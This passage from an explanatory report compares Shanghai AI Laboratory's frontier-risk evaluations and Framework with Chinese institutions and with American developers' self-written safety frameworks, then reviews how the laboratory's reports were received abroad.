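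In January 2026, six months after the Framework was published, CAICT wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action on AI safety. CAICT was writing about AI safety in general, not only extreme risks, so this isn't necessarily a criticism of the Framework. But it suggests that the Framework had not become the standard guide for Chinese industry.

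The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of countries such as Britain. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not test models. Its members, which include CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested models separately. Singer and colleagues added that the quality of these evaluations was sometimes unclear.

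### Rules that American developers write for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI write policies for their own models, and can delay a release if a test goes badly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks overlap with much of what Shanghai AI Laboratory tests. OpenAI's document also covers incident reporting and who is responsible for managing risk, which an outside laboratory can't arrange for a company.

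A company that writes its own rules can also make them vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and some commitments had weakened over time. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

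Companies' reports on their own compliance are also weak evidence. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), xAI reported having substantially implemented its framework. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing overall grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Anthropic ranked first overall, and OpenAI ranked first on risk assessment.

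The laboratory avoids some of these problems by giving models from competing companies the same test, so a reader can compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Kimi-K2 directly. It also has no product launch that depends on either model doing well.

An outside evaluator usually has less access to a model than its developer has. For the first report, the laboratory reached every closed model through the developer's public interface. It therefore tested those models after release, too late for a warning to stop the launch. A developer can test an earlier version or one without safeguards, which makes it easier to find out the worst the model can do. The laboratory concedes that its prompting may have missed some abilities, and its limited access makes that concession more important.

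The greatest difference is in the consequences of a bad result. If the laboratory rated a competitor's model red, that company should, under the Framework, suspend development or deployment, but it could ignore this. American developers' own rules are starting to have legal force. A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework would be hard to violate, so the law may also give companies a reason to promise less.

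### How others have received the reports

Outside praise for the laboratory is mostly for its research as a whole. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits it with much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. MERICS places the laboratory at the forefront of technical safety research, but its source is Concordia AI, which later became the laboratory's partner on the Framework.

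The Framework has some standing among researchers abroad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of several independent proposals for managing frontier risk. The citation is a sign of recognition, not an assessment, and Concordia AI is again among the organisations behind the paper. Bowen Zhou and Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, also sat on the steering committee for Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both organisations therefore have a voice in international discussions, but this is little evidence of the quality of the tests.

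No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments in either report or published a detailed review of them. Bowen Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua University says international AI safety institutions have adopted the first report, but it doesn't name them or explain what adopting the report involved.
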